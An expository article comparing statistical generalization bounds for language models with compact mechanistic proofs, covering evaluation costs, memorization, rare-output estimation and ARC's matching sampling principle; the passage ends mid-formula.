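# Generalization bounds for language models: from a finite text sample to the true text distribution

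## What must a guarantee about a language model specify?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how badly the model can do, on average, on text outside its training sample. These theorems come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what can be inferred about a source from a finite sample. Classical bounds for neural networks were so loose that random guessing would have satisfied them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for large language models.

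A separate line of work does not use statistics. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) treat particular trained networks as fixed functions and prove facts about them from their weights. This approach uses different mathematics from the statistical one, but both require someone to specify which inputs the guarantee covers before starting the proof.

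### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The tokens before a given position form the context. For each context, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

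A model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in the text. With a special end-of-sequence symbol marking where a text ends, the model becomes a single probability distribution over all finite strings. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model this way.

Suppose a model gives probability 1/16 to "The" at the start of a text, 1/64 to "cat" after "The", and 1/4 to "sat" after "The cat". Ignoring the end symbol, the three-token text "The cat sat" then has probability 1/4096. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In base 2, the three tokens have NLLs of 4, 6 and 2 bits, which total 12 bits and average 4 bits per token. Researchers call this average the bits per dimension (BPD). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the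 average is about 2.77 nats per token.

A lower loss is better, but the loss has no upper limit. If the model had given "cat" a probability of one in a billion, the loss on that one token would have been about 30 bits.

### The form of the theorem

Gross and colleagues write the kind of theorem they want in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ge b$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer for that input, and $f$ is a score that compares the right answer with the model's output. $D$ is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers. The expected score over pairs drawn from $D$ is at least the number $b$. For a language model, $t$ would be a context and $l$ the token that follows it. If $f$ is 1 when the model's top prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, the theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy. If $f$ is a loss such as NLL, the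 inequality reverses, and the expected loss is at most $b$.

A guarantee means nothing until it specifies $D$, the distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers (the network design behind most language models) to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy with $D$ uniform over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They copy the largest number to the output, but do so less reliably for numbers up to about 6. Inputs made only of such numbers are about 0.01% of the total, so 99.92% accuracy is compatible with failure on every one of them. A user who needed only small numbers would draw inputs from a different $D$, and the 99.92% figure would not guarantee any level of accuracy on those inputs.

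A precisely defined $D$ can still be a poor choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small language model makes a particular token its top prediction, a problem that requires a formally specified input distribution. The paper uses eight distributions, whose inputs include strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. Each distribution draws its tokens independently, so the "English" inputs are random sequences of words that do not read like real text.

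### The corpus, all strings, or the process behind the corpus

The simplest $D$ is a corpus, a fixed, finite collection of text with equal weight on each document or each token. The expectation is then an ordinary average, which can be computed exactly by running the model on the whole corpus, if there is enough compute. This is called exhaustive evaluation. Gross had this kind of $D$ in mind in an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, where the aim was to bound a model's loss on a chosen set of web text. The result applies only to that text. A lookup table that stored the corpus could predict it almost perfectly and still be useless on new text.

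At the other extreme, $D$ can cover every string up to some length, so no text within that length is missing. One problem is the number of strings, which is multiplied by the size of the vocabulary with each added token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are already about 127 trillion strings of three tokens. A worse problem is how to weight them. If all strings count equally, nearly all the weight falls on gibberish, and after any context every token is equally likely to come next. No model can then do better than uniform guessing, and a model that has learned English does worse.

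One could instead ask for a limit that holds on each string separately. That would cover every distribution over those strings, because an average never exceeds the worst case. Gross and colleagues make a similar point about their small networks. Their proofs split the inputs into groups and bound the score within each, so the same proofs give a bound for any other weighting of the groups, though possibly a poor one. For NLL, the limit would have to be very high, because some string will contain a token to which the model gives very low probability.

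Most people want a guarantee that lies between these two. They care about text like the corpus, including text that isn't in it. The usual way to make this exact is to treat the corpus as a sample from a random process, the text distribution. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that draws whole documents independently, then joins them with end-of-text tokens. $D$ now gives weight to documents that the process could have produced but did not.

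As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes, the true distribution $D$ of a natural language is unknown and complex, and researchers can only approximate it from finite datasets. Anyone who needs a known distribution has to build one. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema generate language-like text from a very large probabilistic grammar derived from a natural corpus. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) instead uses a trained transformer as the source, so the exact probability of every sequence is known. Comparing against these probabilities, which is impossible for human text, showed that models trained on the transformer's output give too little probability to well-formed but rare sequences.

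The number on the right-hand side of a bound doesn't show which $D$ the bound concerns, so it is easy to switch from one $D$ to another without noticing. In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one data point, and the resulting bound is about the text distribution. They also consider sampling fixed-length chunks from the concatenated corpus. The same formula then gives a valid bound, but it concerns the chunks of a fixed, finite dataset. The 2024 paper bounds a third quantity, the tokenwise risk, which is the expected loss when the process redraws each next token while the contexts stay those of the corpus.

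### Risk, gap and the guessing baseline

Write $R(h,x)$ for the loss of a model $h$ on a document $x$. If the corpus consists of documents $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the empirical risk is the average loss on them:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h, x_i)$$

The population risk $R(h)$ is the expected loss on a fresh document from the text distribution. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. If a model averages 3.0 bits per token on its corpus and would average 3.4 on fresh text, the gap is 0.4 bits per token. We can compute the empirical risk by running the model on its corpus, but we cannot measure the population risk directly, so a generalization bound gives an upper limit on it.

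A model can have a small generalization gap and still predict text badly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides population risk into three parts: the irreducible error, which is the randomness in text that would remain even for someone who knew the true process; the approximation gap, which is the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds the irreducible error; and the generalization gap, which is the amount by which population risk exceeds training loss. A model that ignores the context and guesses uniformly has a generalization gap of exactly zero, because it does equally badly on all text.

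That uniform guesser supplies the yardstick for the whole subject. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it gives each a probability of $1/V$, so every token costs $-\log_2(1/V) = \log_2 V$ bits, whatever the text. For GPT-2's vocabulary,

$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.62$$

which makes sense, since 50,257 lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). In nats the figure is about 10.8. An upper bound on BPD is vacuous if it is no lower than this. For the error rate of the model's top prediction the matching threshold is $1 - 1/V$, or 99.998%.

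A bound can be vacuous even when the model is good. For an ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Lotfi and colleagues reported in 2023 a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out text and a bound of 70.76. That bound is true but too loose to be useful. Even a non-vacuous bound may guarantee little. A bound of 15 bits per token would count as non-vacuous, although a model with that loss would have learned almost nothing.

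### Certainty about a stated $D$, and confidence over the draw

A deductive proof in the style of Gross and colleagues consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true expected score under $D$. Running the program on a particular model produces the bound $b$. The program can range from one that does nothing and returns an accuracy of 0%, which is valid but uninformative, to one that carries out the exhaustive evaluation and returns the exact score. If the argument and the computation are correct, the bound holds for the $D$ in the theorem with no probability of error.

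A statistical bound has a different shape. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \varepsilon$$

where the margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of data points grows and widens for models that take longer to describe, for reasons that need a derivation of their own. The number $\delta$ sets the confidence level, and whoever computes the bound chooses it in advance. Suppose it is 0.05. Imagine collecting a new corpus from the same process over and over, training a model on each and computing the bound each time. In the long run at most one corpus in twenty would yield a false bound. This is easy to misread as a promise that the model behaves well on 95% of inputs. The 5% refers to unlucky corpora, and the bound itself concerns an average over inputs, which can hide any number of bad ones.

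Gross and colleagues draw the contrast a little differently, describing earlier statistical work as giving guarantees about what a training procedure produces, whereas they bound particular trained models. That description fits much of the older literature, but it does not separate the two approaches here, because the 2023 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues also apply to one deterministically trained model. The randomness in those bounds comes from the sample.

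Statistical bounds are also available when $D$ is fully known. Filan raises with Gross the possibility of drawing random inputs, checking the outputs, and bounding the accuracy from those. This takes little compute and works well for average performance, but it fails for rare events. Wu and Hilton point out that if a behaviour has a probability far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ inputs will almost always contain no instance of it, so the sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

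A deductive proof cannot replace the statistical bound for human text, because it needs a distribution $D$ that someone can state, and no one can state the process that produced the corpus. Deduction can determine the empirical risk, the first term on the right of the statistical bound. Inferring the population risk from it requires an assumption about how the corpus was produced.

### Two things called compression

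Both groups describe their work as compression, but Gross and colleagues compress the proof, while Lotfi and colleagues compress the model. Exhaustive evaluation runs the model on every input, which leaves a very long record of arithmetic to check. A compact proof bounds the same average with less to check, not counting the time spent finding the proof. Lotfi and colleagues measure the model's description length, which is the number of bits in a code from which a computer could rebuild the trained weights, under a coding scheme fixed before anyone looks at the data.

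Filan was sceptical of the distinction, because several of the compact proofs replace a part of the network with something simpler and then bound the error, which looks a lot like compressing the model. Gross replied that a proof can get shorter even as the model takes more bits to describe. This can happen if a network's layers are made many times wider but the network is trained so that only a few units are active on any one input, because the computation on each input can then shrink.

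Conversely, a model can have a short description and still take a lot of computation to evaluate. Lotfi and colleagues (2023) store a trained network as a short list of numbers plus the random choices that fixed its starting point. They say that their compression need not save running time or memory. The code unpacks into a network of the original size, so evaluating it exhaustively can take as much time and memory as before.

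## What does a proof over a fixed corpus establish, and what does it cost?

We can evaluate a model on every document in a corpus, which is infeasible for most distributions over text. We can treat a corpus of documents $x_1, \dots, x_m$ as the distribution $D$ by giving each document a probability of $1/m$. A model's expected loss under $D$ is then its average loss on the corpus, so the population risk equals the empirical risk. The generalization gap is zero for every model, good or bad, because $D$ gives no weight to text outside the corpus.

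Weighting documents equally can give a different average loss from weighting tokens equally. Suppose a corpus has two documents, one of 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 bits per token and one of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 4 bits per token. The average over documents is 3 bits per token, and the average over tokens is 3.98. A theorem can use either average, as long as it specifies which.

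### The computation as a proof

In the form Gross and colleagues give their proofs, exhaustive evaluation uses a program that runs the model on every document and averages the losses. The argument that this gives a valid bound takes one line, because the program computes the expected loss directly from its definition. Nearly all of the proof is the trace, a record of every addition and multiplication that a checker can verify step by step. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the trace, and they allow any proof system in which checking time is proportional to length. Checking this proof therefore takes about as much computation as running the model on every document.

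Gross and colleagues prove their general arguments for real numbers but run their programs in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. To account for this rounding, someone would have to prove that it changes the computed bound by less than some $\varepsilon$ and the model's own expected score by less than some $\varepsilon'$. A lower bound of $b$ on the score would then weaken to $b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to supply these margins, but leave that work to others.

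Exhaustive evaluation avoids most of this difficulty if the theorem is about the floating-point program and not an idealized network, because the trace records what that program did. But rounding can still make the average wrong. Suppose every token has a loss of 2 bits and a program adds up the losses one at a time in the common 32-bit format. When the total reaches 2²⁵, or about 34 million, neighbouring numbers in that format are 4 apart, so adding 2 rounds back to the same total and the sum stops growing. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, the program would report an average loss of about 0.00003 bits. Programmers avoid this by keeping more digits or adding in small batches, and a complete proof must show that their method works. The theorem also covers only one implementation, since another chip may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

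### What the evaluation costs

Most of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices. For each token, the model multiplies each entry by a number and adds the product to a running sum. This is two operations per parameter, the standard count in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. One pass over a document produces a prediction at every position, so a 1,000-token document takes about $1{,}000 \times 2N$ operations, even though it contains 1,000 different contexts.

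Training takes more computation because the computer also has to work out how to change the parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, counts the operations for a single layer. Computing how the loss depends on the layer's inputs takes two operations per parameter, and computing how it depends on the layer's weights takes another two. Including the original pass, training takes about $6N$ operations per token.

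These counts leave out the part of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) that grows with context length. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), following work by Kaplan and colleagues, treats this part as relatively small when the model's width is more than a twelfth of the context length. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 1,024 tokens, including it would add about 2% to the count.

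In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for LLaMA2-7B, an openly available model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, using a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens called Amber. Running a model of that size on the whole of Amber would take

$$2 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (1.2\times10^{12}) \approx 1.7\times10^{22}$$

operations. Training the model once on the same text would take about 5.0 × 10²², three times as much. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 490 days for the evaluation, and a thousand such chips would need about half a day.

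The losses computed during training cannot replace this evaluation, because each one applies to the model at that step, before its parameters changed again. The finished model needs its own pass over the corpus. If training went through the corpus four times, this extra pass would take a twelfth as much compute as the training run.

In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues said that evaluating their model on the full training set would take too much computation. The training set was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, and they estimated that the evaluation would take three days on eight graphics processors. Part of that time was due to long documents. The model could read only 1,024 tokens at once, so in longer documents they moved this window forward 100 tokens at a time and ran the model again, which meant processing each token beyond the first window about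 ten times. They instead evaluated 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which took 45 minutes on one processor.

A random sample of 10,000 documents is nearly as informative as the full evaluation. With 95% confidence, the error rate over the whole corpus is at most 1.2 percentage points above the rate on the sample, so an academic group has little reason to pay to evaluate the remaining documents. Whether the full evaluation is "prohibitively expensive" depends on the budget, since a company that could afford to train the model could also afford to compute the exact error rate.

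No budget would be enough for every possible string. LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of strings of 1,024 tokens is

$$32{,}000^{1{,}024} \approx 10^{4613}$$

Amber contains only about 1.2 billion stretches of that length.

### How much a shorter proof could save

The set of all strings of 1,024 tokens is enormous but takes only a few words to define. A proof about that set can handle many strings together, which is how the compact proofs for small networks that compare numbers avoid checking every input. Nobody can define a corpus of human text that briefly, so a theorem about a model's average loss on the corpus has to include the text itself, and a checker has to read it.

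Suppose a checker accepts a proof of a model's average score on a corpus without looking at one of the documents. If someone replaced that document with one on which the model does much worse, the average would change, but the checker would still accept the proof of the old figure. Skipping a little text does limited harm when the score has a fixed range. For example, a checker that skips 1% of the corpus and counts all of it as wrong underestimates accuracy by at most one percentage point. This does not work for NLL, because the loss on a single skipped token could be arbitrarily large.

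The need to read each token limits how much compute a shorter proof can save. If reading takes one operation per token and running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 billion, the best conceivable proof is 14 billion times shorter, but the saving is still less than 1.7 × 10²² operations, or a third of the compute used in training. A realistic proof would save less. It might replace the model with one a tenth of the size and prove a limit on how much their losses differ. The saving would then be at most 30% of the compute used in training, and someone would have to find the proof first. The resulting bound would also be looser than the exact average. For a single measurement of average NLL on a corpus, it makes more sense to run the model.

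Someone checking a claim about a corpus may not have to read all of it if they accept a small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) presents a system in which a person with a few samples from an unknown distribution can check an untrusted analyst's claims about it by exchanging messages with the analyst. A similar method might work for a corpus.

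### When running the model costs much more

The case against shorter proofs is weaker when someone wants to know many things about the same model. Some extra questions take almost no extra compute. One pass over the corpus can store the probability that the model gave to each actual token, and the average loss on legal documents, or on documents from a particular year, can be calculated from those stored probabilities. Other questions require new runs. For example, a developer might want to know how the loss changes under each of 1,000 different instructions placed before every document. If each evaluation takes a third of the compute of a training run, all 1,000 would take as much as training the model about 333 times. A proof that captured how the network works could be reused for all of these questions, which would spread out the compute spent on it.

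The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment and funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has encountered another form of the same issue. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a search for short explanations of neural networks that would let an algorithm estimate a network's average output. If there is only one average to estimate, the explanation can simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimates to be accurate across many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

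Evaluation also takes a lot of computation when the score depends on what the model writes. Wu and Hilton show how to turn a vague property into a formal one by using a second model as the judge. For example, a program counts as buggy if GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it contains bugs. Suppose Amber consisted of 1.2 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a 10,000-token answer to every one. Writing the answers would take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to more than three training runs. Having a 700-billion-parameter judge read them all would take another 1.7 × 10²⁵, or more than 300 training runs. Reading the corpus is a negligible part of that total, so a shorter proof could save far more computation here than for NLL.

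These figures assume that the model gives one fixed answer to each document. Language models often choose their tokens at random, according to the probabilities they compute. The expected score then includes an average over every answer the model might give. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so they can't all be evaluated, even for a finite corpus.

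A model's exact average loss on a corpus can sometimes be computed from a summary of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model that looks only at the previous token has at most 50,257 different contexts. Its exact average loss on OpenWebText can be found by counting how often each token follows each other token, running the model once per context, and combining the results using the counts. This takes about 180,000 times fewer predictions than running the model at every position. It doesn't help with ordinary models, because most long contexts occur only once and the table of counts would be about as long as the corpus.

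A shorter summary leaves something out, so the theorem is about the summary. For instance, a result about text from the grammar that Jumelet and Zuidema built would not be a result about the corpus behind it. But reasoning about a distribution with a compact definition can take less compute than running the model. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this for simple networks with random, untrained weights and Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs. It estimates the average output without running the network. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than one from random sampling, though it is not a proven bound.

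### A lookup table with the best possible score

Suppose a program stores every document in the corpus. Given a context, it finds the stored documents that begin with that context and predicts the next token in proportion to how often each token comes next in them. Before the first token, any of the $m$ documents could follow, so the program gives each one a probability of $1/m$, which is a loss of $\log_2 m$ bits per document. With 1.2 billion different documents of 1,000 tokens each, the loss is about 30 bits per document, or 0.03 bits per token. No model can have a lower average loss on this $D$. If the program also received each document's number in the list, its loss would be zero.

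Exhaustive evaluation would prove the figure of 0.03 with certainty, but only for the stored documents. On a new document, the program has nothing to look up once the text differs from everything in storage. If it then guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens, its loss is 14.97 bits per token, the same as that of a model that has learned nothing.

Neural networks can fail in the same way. Lotfi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a network is flexible enough that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, some give wrong answers on test data and others give right ones. Exhaustive evaluation on the training data can't tell these settings apart. Evaluation on a second corpus would expose the lookup table, but it too would prove something only about that corpus.

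In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an algorithm starts with a reason to estimate a network's average output as zero and has no other information about how the network works. It runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. According to ARC, an algorithm that reasons only from the network's structure should estimate the average as $100/2^n$, because it has no information connecting the 100 inputs to the others. An algorithm that relies on sampling would estimate 1, because it assumes the 100 inputs are representative.

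Memorization is sometimes justified, because a corpus contains phone numbers and dates that no general rule could predict. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests a way to judge whether a lookup table is a good explanation of what a network does. The method adds the bits of surprise in the explanation itself to the bits that remain once the explanation is known. The lookup table is good enough unless a general pattern gives a lower total. Average loss on the corpus leaves out the surprise in the explanation itself, so it places no limit on the size of the table.

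### Treating the dataset as the population

With random sampling, results on the inputs someone has checked can support conclusions about those they have not, whether the inputs come from a fixed dataset or an unknown process. In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues use this to handle dependence between pieces of training text. Researchers usually train language models on fixed-length chunks rather than whole documents. Two chunks from the same document are related, so they are not independent draws from the text distribution, and the usual statistical bounds require independence.

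They solve this by changing the population. They join the OpenWebText documents, cut the result into non-overlapping chunks of 1,024 tokens, and treat this finite set of chunks as the whole population. They then sample chunks at random from this set. The draws are independent however similar the chunks are, just as draws from a bag of marbles are independent even if all the marbles are red.

For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, the bound on the average loss over all the chunks was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 12.12 for the bound on whole documents. Although the values are close, the document bound applies to the expected loss on new documents from the process that produced OpenWebText, while the chunk bound applies only to the average loss on OpenWebText itself. The only randomness in the chunk bound is in which chunks ended up in the sample.

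The chunk bound does cover some text outside the sample. OpenWebText has about 8.8 million chunks. If someone draws that many at random with replacement, about 37% of the chunks, or 3.2 million, will never be drawn. A model that had memorized only the sample would do badly on them, and a valid bound has to allow for this. But they are already on disk, and evaluating the model on every chunk would give the exact average loss over the whole dataset. The main advantage of the statistical bound is therefore that it takes less computation.

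A bound over a fixed corpus also gives no protection against a model that has memorized the whole dataset. The bound depends on the model's description length under a coding scheme chosen before the sample is drawn. Because the dataset is not random here, the scheme can depend on it. For example, a single bit could stand for "the lookup table containing all of OpenWebText". The table would then have a very short description and a very low loss, and the bound would correctly certify that it predicts the chunks of OpenWebText almost perfectly.

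Lotfi and colleagues (2024) consider a version of this approach for single tokens. The population would be a finite list of pairs of a context and the token that followed it, and the model would train on a random subset of them. They accept that the resulting bound would be valid but reject the method. It would require a different training procedure, since models normally learn from continuous stretches of text. The guarantee would also cover only held-out pairs that someone had collected in advance and separated from their surrounding text.

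## When is a shorter proof worth more than running the model?

A shorter proof is unlikely to save much computation over running the model on a corpus, because a checker has to read all the text anyway. It can save much more when the inputs are easy to define but too numerous to run the model on. One example is finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to do.

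Each network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues inspected the networks' parameters and found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates the average. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

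### Grouping inputs and assuming the worst

The brute-force proof runs the network on each of the 16.8 million inputs. In a shorter proof, one check has to cover many inputs.

Consider the input (17, 50, 23, 4), for which the right answer is 50. A wrong answer such as 49 beats 50 if a sum with one term for each position is positive. If a 23 adds more to this sum than a 17 does, changing the 17 to a second 23 raises the sum. Otherwise, changing the 23 to a second 17 does not lower it. A network that answers 50 on both (23, 50, 23, 4) and (17, 50, 17, 4) must therefore also answer 50 on the original input. This argument ignores the small effect of a number's position, which the proof covers by assuming the least favourable order.

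Every input reduces in this way to simpler inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ (262,144) ways to choose them, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The proof counts an input as correct only if the network passes the test on all the simpler inputs. This test is sometimes too strict, so the certified accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

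Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They group all the "other" numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume that the input contains the worst member of that group. Similarly, for the direct path, a proof can find the most harmful last number once and assume that it is always present, rather than pairing every last number with every largest number.

The table gives the average results for networks that compare four numbers and for others that compare 20.

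| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Certified accuracy | Operations, 20 numbers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2¹⁴⁸ | infeasible |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

The brute-force counts look high, since two operations per parameter per token would put them nearer 2⁴⁰ and 2¹³⁸, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. With four numbers, brute force is feasible and gives the exact accuracy, so a shorter proof isn't needed. With 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes. Its bound of 88.4% is well below the networks' actual accuracy of about 99.5%, but far above the 1.6% expected from random guessing.

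Going from cubic to sub-cubic saves little here because 64³ is small. It would matter more with a vocabulary like GPT-2's, which has 50,257 tokens, because the cube of that number is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and its square is about 2.5 × 10⁹.

### Why the shortest proofs lose tightness

A proof can use the worst case for each part of a network and still be valid, but those worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of $y$, which lies between 0 and 10, and a second term equal to $-y$ plus or minus 0.1. The score is never below −0.1. A proof that minimizes the terms separately gets 0 for the first and −10.1 for the second, so it shows only that the score is at least −10.1.

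Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of the second term into the first before minimizing. In the example, the first term becomes $y - y = 0$ and the second becomes plus or minus 0.1, so the proof gets the exact answer. The same rearrangement raised the certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof for four numbers from 34.9% to 70.2%, with almost no extra computation. They knew where to use it because they had worked out which quantities in the network barely vary.

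Matrix multiplication causes a harder version of this problem. The model's attention from one number to another depends on a product of four matrices. The largest component of this product tracks the size of the number receiving attention and is about 620 times as large as the next component. A proof that analyses the whole product certified an accuracy of 67.5%. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The error in each matrix was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Even with tighter limits on these errors, a proof that avoids the full product certified only 31.6%.

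Random errors usually cancel to a large extent. If we add 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about 100, but it could be as large as 10,000. A proof must use 10,000 as its bound unless it can establish a smaller one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, the problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers than in the ones they studied, which have one layer and lack the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of an ordinary language model.

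### Using one proof for many distributions

The cubic proof checks groups of inputs separately, so a user with a different $D$ can reuse the checks and change only the weight of each group. Suppose the proof certifies groups that make up 95% of the inputs under the uniform distribution. If only half of another user's inputs come from those groups, the bound for that user is 50%. The way the new $D$ spreads its weight within a certified group doesn't affect the bound, because the check covers every input in the group.

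An adversary can even choose the new $D$, but the bound is 0% if all of $D$'s inputs come from uncertified groups. Gross and colleagues also point out that a proof built for uniform inputs uses most of its computation where the uniform distribution has most of its weight, so it may be loose elsewhere.

### What random sampling can do with the same computation

Random sampling is a strong alternative to a proof when someone wants only an average. The networks that compare 20 numbers have about 9,000 parameters, and one run takes about 350,000 operations. The cubic proof takes as much computation as about 1,500 runs. If a network gave the right answer on 99.5% of those runs, even a simple statistical bound would show, with 95% confidence, that its true accuracy is at least 96%. The cubic proof certifies 88.4%. An unlucky sample can't make the proof wrong, but few users would accept a guarantee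 about eight percentage points lower to avoid that risk.

Sampling also requires no knowledge of how the network works and no formula for $D$, only draws from it. But it can miss rare inputs. For the four-number networks, a sample of 1,500 will probably contain no inputs made up only of the small numbers that the networks copy less reliably.

### Text distributions that someone can write down

A proof of this kind for language models needs a distribution $D$ over text simple enough to reason about. Wu and Hilton use eight such distributions, each of which draws every token independently. In one, the text starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. Another fills a fixed template with random words that begin with given letters.

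The probability of any input is easy to calculate when its tokens are independent, but a result about such inputs tells us little about a model used on ordinary sentences. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* calls independence "a pretty restrictive choice" and suggests using the output of another generative model as the input distribution $D$.

Text from a good generator would be much more realistic. But a proof would have to deal with two networks instead of one, and its result would still be about the generator's text. Anything people write that the generator rarely produces would barely affect the result. If the generator were the model under test, no other model could have a lower expected loss on $D$, however badly the tested model predicted human writing.

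### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton used their distributions to study low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. Their language models had one, two and four layers. For every model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens, each of which is the model's top prediction with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities with 2³² random inputs (about 4 billion), then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ model runs (about 65,000).

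Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, $q$ is the second one and $t$ is the token of interest, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 when the model predicts $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts $t$ on 1 in 100 inputs drawn from $q$, and those inputs are 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. The estimate is then 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton choose $q$ by calculating which changes to the input would raise the model's score for $t$.

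Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the rare output $t$. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, avoids this search. It runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits the final internal state from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial states. The estimated probability of $t$ is the fraction of these states that would produce it.

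Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for examples, because a search can be infeasible. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function for which nobody can, in practice, find an input that produces a particular output. Treating the outputs as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

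Neither method provides a proven bound. Importance sampling is correct on average, but its estimate is usually too low if it misses an important group of inputs. The other method relies on an independence assumption that may be false.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to use a model's structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if catastrophes are too rare to find by random sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the events are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas seeing all three events happen together would take about 10¹⁸.

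ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that an estimator using a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ picks out a question about the network and $x$ is a random input. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of at most roughly the network's own size, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

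$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

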